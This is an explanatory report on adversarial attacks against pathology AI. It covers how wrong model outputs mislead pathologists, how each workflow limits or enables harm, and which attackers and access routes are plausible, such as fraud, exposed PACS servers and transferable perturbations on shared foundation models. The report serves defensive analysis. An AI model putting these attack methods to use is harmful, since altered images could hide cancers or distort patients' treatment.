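Most of these experiments tested wrong statements, but an attack that hides a tumour usually just leaves the slide unflagged. The closest evidence is the eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers. When they had the AI's prompts, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they read alone. Their gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that a missing prompt can alter the search as well as the final judgement.

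The results look like this side by side:

| Task and readers | Source of the errors | Correct without the wrong output | Correct with the wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer type, grades 1 and 2 (Kiani and colleagues) | The model's own | 91.7% (unaided, all slides of these grades) | 65.4% |
| Liver cancer type, grade 3 (Kiani and colleagues) | The model's own | 76.0% (unaided, all slides of this grade) | 31.0% |
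| Laryngeal carcinoma (*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*) | The model's own | at most 71% (unaided, same slides) | 60% |
| Mammogram rating, very experienced radiologists (Sánchez) | Planted | 82.3% (with correct suggestions) | 45.5% |
| Breast cancers that the AI missed (Sánchez) | The model's own | 71% (unaided, same cases) | 39% |

The larynx figures are calculated from the counts. The pathologists found the carcinoma in 29 of the 48 readings with the model. In five of the other 19, they had found it without the model, so they were right without it in at most 34 of the 48.

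Accuracy fell in every row, but the rows don't measure the same quantity because the comparison groups and the difficulty of the images differ. The larynx study shows the smallest fall. It is the only pathology study here that concerns missed cancer, but it used only six slides.

### Of 100 wrong outputs, how many become wrong reports?

In Kiani and colleagues' study, eleven readers each read 80 slides with the assistant, and the model was wrong in 139 of the 880 readings. Judging roughly from the width of the published confidence intervals, about 104 of those 139 readings (75%) were of the easier grade 1 and 2 tumours and 35 (25%) were of grade 3 tumours, the hardest.

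| Who makes the diagnosis | Wrong reports on grades 1 and 2 (75 slides) | Wrong reports on grade 3 (25 slides) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| A pathologist who sees the wrong output | 26 | 17 | 43 |
| A pathologist without the model, at the average error rate for each grade | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the laboratory released the model's results unchecked, all 100 errors would reach patients. With a pathologist reading each slide, 43 would, which is still more than three times as many errors as the same pathologists would make without the model.

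The estimate of 12 wrong reports is probably too low, because it assumes that the slides the model got wrong were of average difficulty for their grade. The odds ratio accounts for their difficulty. When the model's output was wrong, the pathologists gave 79 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which is odds of 1.3. Dividing by the odds ratio of 0.253 gives odds of about 5.2 without the assistant, or 84% correct. That means about 16 wrong reports rather than 12, with a range of about nine to 28 given the uncertainty in the odds ratio. The conversion is approximate, because the ratio comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences between readers and between slides.

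A simple formula separates the two ways in which a wrong output can end in a wrong report:

share of wrong reports = m + (1 − m) × s

Here m is the share of these slides that pathologists would get wrong without the model, and s is the share of otherwise correct pathologists who change to the wrong answer when they see the output. With m at 0.16 and 43% of reports wrong, s is about 0.32. In the larynx study, the corresponding figure is at least five out of 34, or 15%.

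In the earlier example, an attack made a model miss 80 of 100 cancers, and m was 0.1. If s were 0.32 there too, about 31 of those 80 patients would get a wrong report.

### Why an attack might do less harm than these figures suggest

The calculation relies on a model's natural mistakes, which tend to occur on slides that people also find difficult. In Kiani and colleagues' study, grade 3 tumours made up about one in eight slides but a quarter of the wrong outputs. All six laryngeal carcinomas that the model missed had crushed tissue, were cut at an awkward angle or looked unusual, such as cancer growing beneath a normal surface. Pathologists working without AI had already missed some of these carcinomas.

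An adversarial perturbation can make a model fail even on a textbook example. Foote and colleagues changed the model's answer on every tile they attacked individually. A pathologist has much stronger evidence against a benign output when looking at a field of obvious cancer than when looking at a few crushed cells.

Both m and s should then be small, because the pathologist rarely misses such a tumour alone and has little reason to give way to a wrong output. In the liver study, s was about 0.29 for the easier tumours and 0.59 for the hardest, if m is taken from the average unaided error rate for each grade. If m were 0.02 and s were 0.05 for unmistakable cancers, about seven in 100 wrong outputs would become wrong reports. The 0.05 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If s stayed at 0.32, about 33 in 100 would.

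Pathologists in these experiments also had less information than they would at work. Kiani and colleagues withheld the patient's history, scans and laboratory results, and the pathologists couldn't order extra stains, which often settle the diagnosis in practice. Rosbach and colleagues showed participants single areas of tissue without clinical information, and they acknowledge that participants may have been less careful than in their daily work. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. These differences probably made the pathologists more likely to accept wrong outputs than they would be in a hospital.

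### Why an attack might do more

An attacker could choose slides as hard to diagnose as the grade 3 liver tumours. Pathologists might then report the wrong diagnosis for 69 of every 100 wrong model outputs.

Attacks may also produce more confident errors. All six missed laryngeal carcinomas had low confidence scores, which gave the pathologists a reason to be careful, although the less experienced ones ignored it. The formula for an adversarial input maximizes the model's error, which usually moves the output well past the threshold, so the software might display a benign result with high confidence.

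Pathologists seem to give more weight to a model's output when its confidence is high, which would make a confident error more dangerous. In the larynx study, the model raised the pathologists' agreement with the expert diagnoses from 0.73 to 0.81 when its confidence was high, but only from 0.52 to 0.53 when its confidence was low, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, the pathologists rejected both of the confident false carcinomas. Two slides are too few to settle the question, and those errors were false alarms that the pathologists could check by examining the tissue the model had picked out.

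The model also erred often in these experiments, in about 16% of assisted readings in the liver study and on 43% of the examinations in the X-ray study. Seeing so many errors may have made participants more cautious than they would be in a laboratory where the model seldom fails.

Most of the large falls in accuracy occurred in tasks where readers knew there was something to classify. Every slide in the liver study contained cancer, and the pathologists only had to decide which kind. In routine work, a slide that the software doesn't flag may contain nothing, and the pathologist has to decide how long to keep looking. The breast readers' results suggest that accuracy can fall further in this situation, but the researchers had deliberately filled their test set with AI errors.

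An attack strong enough to be faintly visible could make the tissue harder to judge and also put a wrong diagnosis beside it. Foote and colleagues showed their pathologist altered tiles without a model's output, and Kiani and colleagues showed theirs wrong outputs on unaltered slides, so neither experiment tested both effects at once. Adding the two effects together would be a guess, because a pathologist who notices something odd about the image might trust the output less.

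## Which workflows and tasks leave the pathologist something to check

In the experiments on wrong outputs, readers always had an image they could compare with the output. But in some laboratory workflows nobody opens the slide, and for some tasks a pathologist can't tell from the tissue whether the output is right.

### What happens in each workflow when an attack succeeds

When the software does a second read, an attack that makes it miss a cancer still leaves the laboratory with the pathologist's unaided reading of that slide. If the attack makes the software flag benign tissue, the pathologist reopens the slide, looks at the marked area and perhaps orders a stain.

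This protection lasts only if the software enforces the order of events, as it did in Articulate Pro. Otherwise, a busy pathologist could look at the output first, and the laboratory would unintentionally be running a concurrent read.

In a concurrent read, the pathologist sees a false all-clear while still searching. The tumour is visible, but the liver and larynx studies suggest that between one in seven and one in three pathologists who would have been right alone would accept the wrong output. After a false alarm, the pathologist can examine the marked spot.

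When a model triages slides, the safeguard depends on what happens to the lowest-ranked ones. If the model only sets the reading order, a cancer slide that an attack has moved down the list may wait days, or weeks in a laboratory with a long backlog. The pathologist then reads it among slides that are nearly all benign, the setting in which cytologists overlooked more abnormal cells. If the laboratory files the lowest-ranked slides without reading them, nobody sees the cancer.

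A false alarm in triage moves a benign slide to the top of the list, which does little harm if it happens once. An attacker who altered hundreds of benign slides could push real cancers down the list and delay the diagnosis of patients whose slides were untouched.

When an AI system reports results without a pathologist's review, it reports a missed cancer as benign. It also reports false positives, but the harm they cause depends on the next step in the patient's care. If doctors confirm every positive result with another test, that test replaces the pathologist's check, but if they go straight to surgery, there is no check before the operation. Negative results rarely lead to further tests, so a missed cancer is less likely to be corrected.

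| Workflow | The attack makes the model miss a cancer | The attack makes the model report a cancer that isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Second read | The pathologist's own diagnosis stands, without the software's help | The pathologist reopens the slide and may order a stain |
| Concurrent read | The pathologist searches the slide with a false all-clear on the screen | The pathologist examines the marked area and may order a stain |
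| Triage, pathologists read every slide | The pathologist reads the slide late and perhaps briefly | A benign slide jumps the queue, and many such slides delay other patients |
| Triage, lowest-ranked slides stay unread | Nobody reads the slide | A benign slide jumps the queue, and many such slides delay other patients |
| Autonomous use | The patient gets a benign report | The patient gets a cancer report, which a later test may or may not correct |

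### An invented example with 1,000 slides

Imagine a laboratory that scans 1,000 prostate slides, one per patient, 100 of which contain cancer. An attacker perturbs ten of the cancer slides, and the model misses all ten. The laboratory and its numbers are invented, although some are close to figures from the studies described earlier:

- A pathologist working alone misses 10 of every 100 cancers.
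- A second read by a working model reduces this to 6.
- The model alone misses 3 of every 100 cancers if nobody interferes with it.
- A pathologist who sees the model's output while reading misses 5 of every 100 cancers that the model flagged, and 40 of every 100 that it didn't.

| Workflow | Missed cancers, no attack | Missed cancers, ten slides attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 10 |
| Second read | 6 | 6 |
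| Concurrent read | 6 | 9 |
| Triage, pathologists read every slide | 6 | 9, and the attacked slides wait longest |
| Triage, unflagged slides stay unread | 8 | 17 |
| Autonomous use | 3 | 13 |

The autonomous laboratory outperforms the others only when no one attacks it. In the second-read laboratory, an attack adds less than one missed cancer on average. Triage with unread slides does worst, because a cancer is caught only if the model flags it and the pathologist then recognises it.

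The result for concurrent reading depends heavily on the invented figure of 40. If pathologists missed only 24 of every 100 unflagged cancers, as the lower estimate of their deference implies, the laboratory would miss about seven cancers instead of nine. Greater care by the pathologists would barely change the last two rows, because the ten attacked slides never reach them.

The table does not include time savings, which are why anyone considers the riskier workflows. A second read saves no time, and hospitals that are short of pathologists have a strong reason to let some slides go unread.

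### The sponge test for Barrett's oesophagus

Project DELTA's sponge test for Barrett's oesophagus is a well-documented case of triage that leaves some slides unread. The laboratory stains each sample with H&E, mainly to check its quality, and uses an antibody to the protein TFF3 to stain goblet cells brown. Goblet cells don't normally occur in the oesophagus, so they are the main sign of Barrett's.

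In *Triage-driven diagnosis of Barrett's esophagus for early detection of esophageal adenocarcinoma*, Gehrung, Crispin-Ortuzar and colleagues built the triage system with 4,662 slides from 2,331 patients and modelled its eight classes on how pathologists judge these samples. According to the Cambridge Biomedical Campus, pathologists who read everything found 82% of the patients with Barrett's, the fully automated version found 73%, and triage found 83%. Specificity was 93% in all three. In the research group, where half the patients had the condition, triage cut the pathologists' workload by 66%. The developers expect a cut of about 57% in ordinary practice, where fewer patients have it.

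Triage matched the pathologists because the samples the model was uncertain about were mostly the hard ones, and those went to a person. An attack breaks the link between uncertainty and difficulty, because the sample it hides may be full of brown goblet cells that a pathologist would probably see within seconds. The workflow therefore keeps the pathologist from seeing the attacked slides where the error would be easiest to correct.

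The developers' accounts differ on what happens to low-quality samples. Redrup Hill and colleagues list them among the fully automated cases, but Cancer Research UK Cambridge Institute's *AI could ease pressure on diagnostic services for Barrett’s oesophagus* reports that they had priority for expert assessment. The difference would matter if an attacker made the AI classify a good sample as poor, because a pathologist would recognise the mistake, while an automated result would send the patient for a repeat test.

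NICE's *Capsule sponge tests for detection of Barrett's oesophagus and early-stage oesophageal cancer* (2026), from the body that assesses treatments and tests for the National Health Service, sets out what follows each result in England. A patient with an insufficient sample should have another test or an endoscopy within three months, so a false "insufficient" result mostly causes delay. A patient whose sample shows no goblet cells and nothing else abnormal gets no endoscopy, and doctors manage the symptoms. A false negative on the TFF3 slide could therefore go undetected for years.

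It is less clear how much harm that does. Barrett's is not cancer, and NICE cites a trial in which patients who had an endoscopy every two years did not live statistically significantly longer than patients who had one only when needed. Missing early cancer would be far worse. The laboratory that currently analyses the English samples also looks for abnormal cells on the H&E slide and stains for p53, a protein that can reveal cancerous or precancerous changes. An abnormal result on either test leads to an urgent endoscopy. NICE describes the TFF3, H&E and p53 analyses for every sample and mentions no automated reading. As long as a pathologist examines the H&E and p53 slides, an attack on a TFF3 model alone can't hide an early cancer.

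### What the people involved wanted

The workshops on this test brought together 31 people, including pathologists, developers, lawyers, ethicists and patient representatives. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023), which describes them, reports general agreement that pathologists should keep the most difficult cases, such as those with abnormal-looking cells, and that the software should refer unusual samples to them. Participants also worried that automating too little could do harm. "Humans should not always stay in the loop," one said, arguing that an overloaded health service wouldn't earn patients' trust either.

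They agreed that responsibility must stay with human experts. This is awkward for the majority of samples, which are automated, because the responsible expert hasn't seen the slide. Some feared that over-reliance on the software would in effect turn its report into the diagnosis, when it was meant as one piece of evidence. Others asked how junior pathologists would learn, since they build their expertise by looking at whole slides, including ordinary ones.

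A pathologist who sees only the samples a model flags as unusual will miss any that an attack has made the model treat as ordinary. To catch these, someone would also have to check a share of the samples the model treats as ordinary, so triage would save less work.

### Proposals to leave more slides unread

Bouzid, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling large-scale screening of Barrett’s esophagus using weakly supervised deep learning*, trained one model to find Barrett's on H&E slides and another on TFF3 slides. They proposed two workflows in which pathologists never see the samples that the models classify as negative.

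In one workflow, both models read every sample, and a pathologist reviews it if either model finds signs of Barrett's. Pathologists would review 48% of samples, and the workflow found every case they had diagnosed when they read all the samples. Its specificity was also perfect, but only because Bouzid and colleagues treated the pathologists' reading as the right answer. The perfect sensitivity also needs some caution, because one laboratory had stained all the samples and, if the result rests on the 87 positive samples that Bouzid and colleagues held back for testing, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

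In the other workflow, the H&E model screens the samples alone, and only those it flags get a TFF3 stain and a pathologist's review. This reduces staining and review to 37% of samples, but sensitivity falls to 91%.

The H&E-only workflow would be much easier to defeat. An attacker must alter two scans when both models have to agree that a sample is negative, but only one when the H&E model decides alone. Because of that altered scan, the laboratory would also skip the stain that would have turned the goblet cells brown. It would still have the tissue block, but no reason to cut another slice from it.

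With these workflows, pathologists might miss fewer of the cases that reach them, because people find targets more reliably when the targets are more common. Bouzid and colleagues expect 17% to 19% of reviewed samples to show Barrett's, compared with 5% to 12% when pathologists read everything.

Bouzid and colleagues also describe a lower-risk option in which pathologists review every slide with the models' help, and they call the choice of workflow an area of active research.

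Similar savings have since been reported for the p53 stain. MedPath's *Capsule sponge test combined with biomarkers shows promise* reports that, in a study of patients with known Barrett's, machine learning reduced the share of samples needing a pathologist's p53 review to 32% without missing a positive case. The p53 result matters more for the patient's immediate safety than the TFF3 result, because an abnormal p53 result leads to an urgent endoscopy. If a laboratory used machine learning to reduce review of both stains, a pathologist might look at neither for most patients, and those patients would lose the independent protection that each stain offers against an attack on the other.

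Some proposals are more cautious. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes a system that sent 98.9% of bowel polyps containing cancer or severe precancerous changes to a specialist and marked 83% of normal or mildly abnormal polyps as not needing priority. About one serious polyp in 90 would join the ordinary queue, but a pathologist would still read it. The review recommends a standard pathology examination for every removed polyp.

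It can be hard to tell which kind of workflow produced a published workload saving. *Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence* praises Paige Prostate for showing that AI can reduce the number of slides that need reading, although the FDA authorised it only as a second read. A hospital that bought it to reduce the number of slides read would lose the protection of having a pathologist read every slide.

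### How far the eye can check different outputs

Even a pathologist who reads every slide can check some outputs better than others. Zarella and colleagues sort pathology algorithms by whether they detect something, characterise it, quantify it or predict something that the slide doesn't directly show. The outputs get harder to check by eye in roughly that order.

Finding a tumour is the easiest output to check, because the tissue itself shows whether the software is right.

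Pathologists can also see the evidence for a tumour's grade, but they often disagree about grading. Saraf and colleagues cite a study of 96 prostate biopsies in which the original and expert grades fully agreed in only 72% of cases. Their own model matched the expert panel's grade on only 57 of 109 malignant slides, and more often graded too high than too low. A pathologist used to such disagreements has little reason to suspect an attack that shifts the grade by one step, although that shift can change the treatment.

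A large area of tissue contains too many cells to recount by hand, so pathologists estimate. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists' unaided estimates of tumour cell percentage were off by about 14 percentage points on average. An attack that moved a model's figure from 20% to 30% would take a sample across the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing, yet the change would be smaller than that average error. An overlay that colours the counted cells helps, since the pathologist can inspect a small area closely. But small shifts are much harder to notice than large ones, and near a threshold a small shift may be enough for the attacker.

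Models that predict a molecular marker from an H&E slide use patterns that pathologists can't reliably read. Some cancers have a typical appearance that goes with a marker, so an experienced pathologist may find a prediction surprising. Surprise is a reason to order a test, but it can't establish whether the prediction is wrong.

### Laboratory tests that can stand in for the eye

Laboratory tests can detect many markers that a pathologist can't see by eye. An antibody stain shows directly whether a breast cancer has oestrogen receptors. Antibody stains or a DNA test can show whether a bowel cancer has microsatellite instability, a DNA repair defect that helps predict whether immunotherapy might work. These tests use tissue from the block, so altering the H&E scan doesn't affect them. But if the laboratory also scans the stained slide and has a model read it, an attacker who can alter one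 scan may be able to alter the other.

Confirmatory tests protect against attacks only while the laboratory keeps doing them, and saving tests is one of the main attractions of the models. If a laboratory confirmed every prediction with a stain, the model would add cost and little benefit. Confirming only the positive predictions is cheaper and still corrects false positives, but a patient whose marker an attack has hidden gets neither the test nor the drug.

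Pathologists also order fewer stains when they have a model to consult. *Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence* cites a study of AI-assisted prostate grading in which pathologists requested 21% fewer antibody stains and 39% fewer second opinions, both of which can catch a wrong output.

A breast cancer trial shows how hard this is to judge. In *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, a non-randomised trial at one hospital, pathologists examined sentinel lymph nodes, the nodes that a breast cancer usually reaches first. Pathologists who had the software averaged 3 minutes 41 seconds on the H&E slides of a case, compared with 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, even though they had more slides to look at. They also examined antibody-stained slides for significantly fewer nodes.

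Some of that reduction is harmless, because a pathologist who has already found a metastasis doesn't need a stain to find it. Skipping the stain because the software found nothing is dangerous. The pathologists' sensitivity was 60% with the software and 56% without it, so they still missed many metastases without the stain, and it remained an important back-up. A laboratory could tell the two situations apart by counting skipped stains separately for positive and negative software outputs.

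### Predictions that only time can check

No stain can confirm how long a patient will live or whether a drug will work. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested their attacks only on cancer classification, which they named as a limitation. They pointed out that an error in predicting a patient's response to therapy would have more serious consequences, and that a pathologist couldn't check the prediction directly because the harm from an error appears only later.

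Even when the harm appears, it may not show that the score was wrong. Suppose an altered scan gives a woman a 5% risk that her breast cancer will return, when the original would have given 30%. Her doctors decide against chemotherapy, and the cancer returns four years later. Nobody can conclude from this that the score was wrong, because one in 20 women with a true risk of 5% would also relapse. A hospital could discover the error only by following many patients with similar scores and finding more relapses than predicted, which would not work if the attacker had targeted a single patient.

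In 2022, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues named two tools of this kind that were already on the market, Stratipath Breast and Histotype Px Colorectal, which predict survival from slides. From public information, they presumed that both used convolutional networks, the type that their faint attacks misled most easily.

The FDA has since authorised ArteraAI Prostate and cleared ArteraAI Breast. Before the prostate tool runs, the FDA requires the pathologist to find the cancer and choose the slide. These steps ensure that the software gets the most relevant tissue, but they don't test the result. If someone perturbed the scan after the pathologist chose the slide, the pathologist could do everything the FDA requires and still pass on a wrong prediction.

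Doctors can partly judge whether a score is plausible, because they know the tumour's grade and size and, for prostate cancer, a blood test result. A very low risk score for a large, aggressive tumour would look odd. But hospitals buy these tools to distinguish between patients whose ordinary risk factors look much the same. For a patient whose risk factors are in the middle of the range, a high score and a low score would both seem reasonable, and an attacker could choose either.

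For some breast cancers, a doctor can also order a gene-expression test, which estimates the risk of relapse from the activity of genes in the tumour. A large disagreement between this estimate and the slide-based score would at least be a reason to investigate. But a hospital that chose the slide-based score because it is cheaper or faster is unlikely to order both.

A second read can't help here either, because the pathologist has no independent opinion about the outcome to record first.

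## Who could tamper with slide images, and how likely it is

A pathologist's skill at catching altered slide images matters only if somebody alters them. A sceptic can argue that few people have a reason to, and that anyone with enough access to change a patient's scan could hurt that patient more easily in other ways. Counting attacks won't settle how likely they are, because a successful one would look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Any estimate has to be based on who would gain, what they would need and what has already happened.

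### Who would gain

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) focuses on financial motives. It describes American medical billing, where insurers process billions of claims a year and some providers already cheat, for example by upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Insurers use software to look for this, and many have begun to ask for images or text as proof.

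Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier flags the picture as suspicious. Finlayson and colleagues expect dishonest clinics to begin by sending pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checked that each picture came from the right patient, the next step would be to alter the real picture until the classifier flagged it.

Drug companies could have a similar motive. If a regulator accepted a model's measurements as the result of a trial, a company could perturb the images taken after treatment. Insurers might cheat too. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical insurer that must cover eye surgery for every patient a model diagnoses with diabetic eye disease. The insurer could alter mildly positive images so that it pays for fewer operations.

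Mirsky and colleagues listed motives including murder and forcing a political candidate to step down by adding a cancer to their scan. They also described a ransom scheme in which a criminal alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* adds a motive for researchers, who could manipulate data to make their own model look better than it is.

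### Which schemes would get past a pathologist

In the billing examples, the cheat only has to mislead the insurer's software. A pathology laboratory might perturb the scan of a benign biopsy so that an insurer's model confirms cancer and the clinic can bill for treatment. An independent pathologist who audited the case would see benign tissue, but the laboratory's own pathologist might be part of the fraud. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Verification depends on the pathologist being honest, and some of the people with the best access to the images and the clearest motive to alter them are pathologists or their employers.

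Even an honest auditor would struggle to detect tampering if it were limited to borderline images, on which specialists already disagree. Finlayson and colleagues thought human review could hardly detect this. Prostate grading would offer many such images, because pathologists often differ by a grade.

A dishonest drug trial would be harder to hide. Suppose a model estimates how much tumour remains in tissue removed after treatment, and somebody perturbs every scan in the treated group to lower the estimate by five percentage points. Pathologists' estimates are typically off by about 14 points, so a pathologist who read one slide would have no grounds to object. But if 100 independent readings erred upwards as often as downwards, their average would be off by only a point or two, and a consistent five-point gap between the model and the pathologists would stand out.

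Someone who perturbs a slide image to keep a particular patient's cancer from being treated is unlikely to succeed if a pathologist reads the slide, unless the cancer is small or treatment depends on a risk score. An insurer that wanted to avoid paying for chemotherapy would benefit from a falsely low score.

The ransom scheme works by creating doubt, so a careful reading doesn't defeat it. A pathology laboratory could at least go back to its glass slides, though that would take a great deal of work, whereas a patient whose only CT scan is suspect may need another scan.

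### What an attacker would need

An attacker needs to reach the image before the model processes it. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, distinguish insiders from people who break in. Insiders committing billing or trial fraud may already handle the images at work, so they wouldn't need to break in.

Outside investigators have found medical images stored on poorly protected servers. Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a central server that receives images and sends them to doctors' screens. Mirsky and colleagues found 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries.

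Replacing an image unnoticed takes more than being able to view it, but Mirsky and colleagues showed that it can be done. In a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), they intercepted and altered CT scans on a working hospital network. They think health care is vulnerable partly because its security policies focus more on protecting patients' privacy than on whether anyone has changed the data.

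This evidence comes from radiology, where nearly all images are digital. In the College of American Pathologists' survey, only about a quarter of practices scanned slides, so most had no scans for an attacker to alter. Attackers will have more opportunities as more laboratories scan slides and send the images to outside companies for analysis. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) predicts that the threat will become more relevant as AI becomes part of image archives, triage systems and cloud services.

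The attacker also needs some idea of how the model will respond. Bortsova and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case, in which the attacker has no access to the product itself but designs the alteration on another model and relies on both making the same mistake. In their experiments on eye photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node slides, attacks designed on one model worked far better on the second when both had started from a network trained on the same everyday photographs, and considerably worse when the two had learned from different medical images. A manufacturer's private slide collection therefore provides some protection.

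Having the patient's image also helps an attacker. In a 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues compared noise tailored to individual tiles with noise designed for any image. The tailored noise made the model misclassify every tile it was made for, but accuracy on other tiles stayed at 95%. An attacker who wants to harm one patient would therefore do best to have a copy of that patient's scan, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to get in time.

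### Easier ways to do harm

Sceptics have a strong argument that adversarial attacks on slide images are unlikely, because someone who can change a stored scan may also be able to delete it, attach it to another patient or change the report. None of this requires any knowledge of AI. A perturbation is an especially odd choice if a pathologist will read the slide, because it leaves the cancer visible.

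*Jekyll* (2021), a paper on forging disease in medical images, describes ordinary adversarial noise as ineffective where a professional examines the image, and proposes changing the visible signs of disease instead.

This argument should reduce concern about perturbations in laboratories where pathologists read every slide, but not about tampering as a whole. A capable attacker who expects a pathologist to look has reason to switch to content manipulation, which the pathologist is much less likely to catch.

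Bortsova and colleagues thought perturbations were a more likely threat than forged anatomy, because forgeries were hard to make convincing and could require many training images, while faint noise always left a realistic picture. Their view was reasonable in 2020, but image generators have improved since. It still holds where nobody reads the slide, because a perturbation is then enough.

The argument that attackers have easier methods is also weaker for fraud than for violence. A fraudster needs the deception to stay hidden, and simple methods leave traces. Finlayson and colleagues note that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a picture borrowed from another patient. A perturbed image is still the patient's own. It also gives the fraudster an excuse, because the wrong output looks like a software error, whereas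 an altered report is evidence of a crime.

### One weakness in many products

Shared foundation models reduce how much an attacker has to know. Wang and colleagues' fixed pattern took about 13 minutes to make on a single workstation, and it also worked on models they had not used to design it. They call foundation models "centralized vulnerabilities" because a weakness in one may affect every diagnostic tool built on it.

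Their experiments don't establish their claim that even proprietary and possibly FDA-regulated systems "can be compromised without access to the model". They attacked seven publicly available models, all vision transformers, and in this version of the paper they tested only small tiles. A commercial product may use different image preparation, private training data and its own method of combining tiles. The carry-over makes an attack on such a product more plausible, but someone would have to test the product to know whether the attack works. The chest X-ray paper likewise lists carry-over between independently trained models as a question for future work.

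Shared models also make it harder to estimate the number of altered slides from the number of attackers. One person with access to a widely used scanning or analysis service could affect many laboratories at once. An attack on that scale would probably produce enough strange outputs for someone to notice, but patients could receive wrong reports first.

### What has happened so far

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". In 2026, the chest X-ray paper still described them as "theoretically" possible. These statements only partly support the sceptics, because a hospital that doesn't look for altered images has little chance of finding one.

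Forecasts are not much help in estimating how likely tampering is. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2019 market report predicting that 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems through 2022 would involve adversarial inputs, stolen models or poisoned training data (data that somebody has corrupted before a model learns from it). That percentage alone doesn't show how many attacks to expect.

Ordinary cyberattacks on health care are much better documented than tampering with slide images. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for hospitals in south-east London, with ransomware, which locks computer systems until the owner pays. Hospitals postponed operations and appointments because they couldn't get blood results as usual, and the criminals published stolen data. This shows that outsiders can get far enough into a pathology provider's systems to disrupt patient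 care. But the criminals didn't attack a diagnostic model, and locking a system is very different from quietly changing one image inside it. The attack also supports the sceptics' view that criminals who want money have little reason to tamper with images, since crude disruption was enough to put heavy pressure on the company.

### Rare attacks give pathologists no practice

If attacks are very rare, they add little to the total harm from wrong outputs. At the invented rates used earlier for a concurrent read, the model would miss 300 cancers by accident in 100,000 slides, and about 120 of them would stay missed after the pathologist's read. If somebody alters one cancer slide among the 100,000, the expected number of missed cancers rises by less than one. A laboratory with a limited budget should probably spend most of it on reducing the accidental misses.

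Because attacks are rare, pathologists also hardly ever practise catching one. A pathologist who reads 50 slides a day would see that single altered slide about once in nine years. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and pathologists wouldn't learn from experience either. If they overruled the model on an altered slide, they would probably record a software error, and if they accepted the wrong output, they might never find out.

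Although the expected harm is low, a hospital that waited for the first confirmed attack might remain exposed for years afterwards, because hospital software is slow to change. As late as 2013, most American hospitals still used a disease-coding scheme published in 1978, even though its replacement had come out in 1990. Finlayson and colleagues discuss the argument for waiting as the "procrastination principle", an idea from the early internet that it can be better to leave a problem until it is well understood. Acting too soon could commit hospitals to clumsy rules against the wrong threat, but the principle suits systems that people can change quickly.

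### Failures that nobody intended

Pathologists get much more practice with accidental failures than with attacks. At the same invented rates, the model would miss a cancer about once every seven working days for a pathologist reading 50 slides a day. Foote and colleagues point out that developers can't build a test set that covers every variation in staining and scanning. To catch these misses, a pathologist has to find a tumour without the model's help, as they would have to in an attack.

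Catching a model's natural errors is imperfect practice for catching attacks. The slides a model naturally misses tend to be harder than those an attack can hide. A change of stain or scanner also usually affects many slides at once, so several people may notice that the software has become unreliable. Someone altering a single scan would leave no such pattern.

Foote and colleagues recommend attacking models during testing, partly to see how they might perform under everyday variation. This would make the research useful even if nobody ever attacked a hospital. However, Finlayson and colleagues stress that adversarial noise has almost no chance of occurring naturally. How well a model withstands attack may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles a new scanner, and vice versa.

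*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored 20 foundation models on how well they withstand accidental image differences that have no biological meaning. The models ranked in nearly the same order on three sets of test images, with a correlation of about 0.90. A laboratory could use such a ranking to choose a model that makes fewer accidental errors, which would also make the remaining errors easier to notice.

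Contaminating tissue is the closest accidental equivalent of content manipulation. Fragments of one patient's sample sometimes end up on another patient's slide during preparation, so the pathologist can see real cancer cells that belong to someone else. Pathologists know to suspect this when a fragment doesn't match the surrounding tissue or the clinical history. The same suspicion could expose a tumour pasted into a scan, and the pathologist could confirm it by checking the glass slide, where the tumour would be missing. With contamination, the glass slide shows the same false tumour as the scan. Experience with contamination doesn't prepare pathologists to notice that a tumour has been removed from a scan.

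## Ways to strengthen the check, and protections that do not depend on it

A laboratory can change how its pathologists use a model so that they are more likely to catch a wrong output. Makers and hospital IT departments can also harden the model against altered images or keep such images from reaching it. Researchers have tested only some of these measures, several of them on radiology images rather than slides.

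### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the output

The simplest change is to hide the model's output until the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis, as the software did in the second-read stage of Articulate Pro. A false negative from the model then can't influence the pathologist's initial search of the slide. The laboratory also has a record of the diagnosis before and after the output was shown, so it can count how often the output changed a diagnosis and check whether the change was right.

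This doesn't stop a pathologist from giving up a correct diagnosis once the output appears. The risk is smaller if the software can influence the diagnosis in only one direction. Galen Second Read runs on cases the pathologist has already called benign, so it can only prompt another look. With grades and percentages, neither direction is safe, because the model's figure may lead the pathologist to raise or lower a correct estimate. A laboratory could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the output to settle any change that crosses a threshold for testing or treatment.

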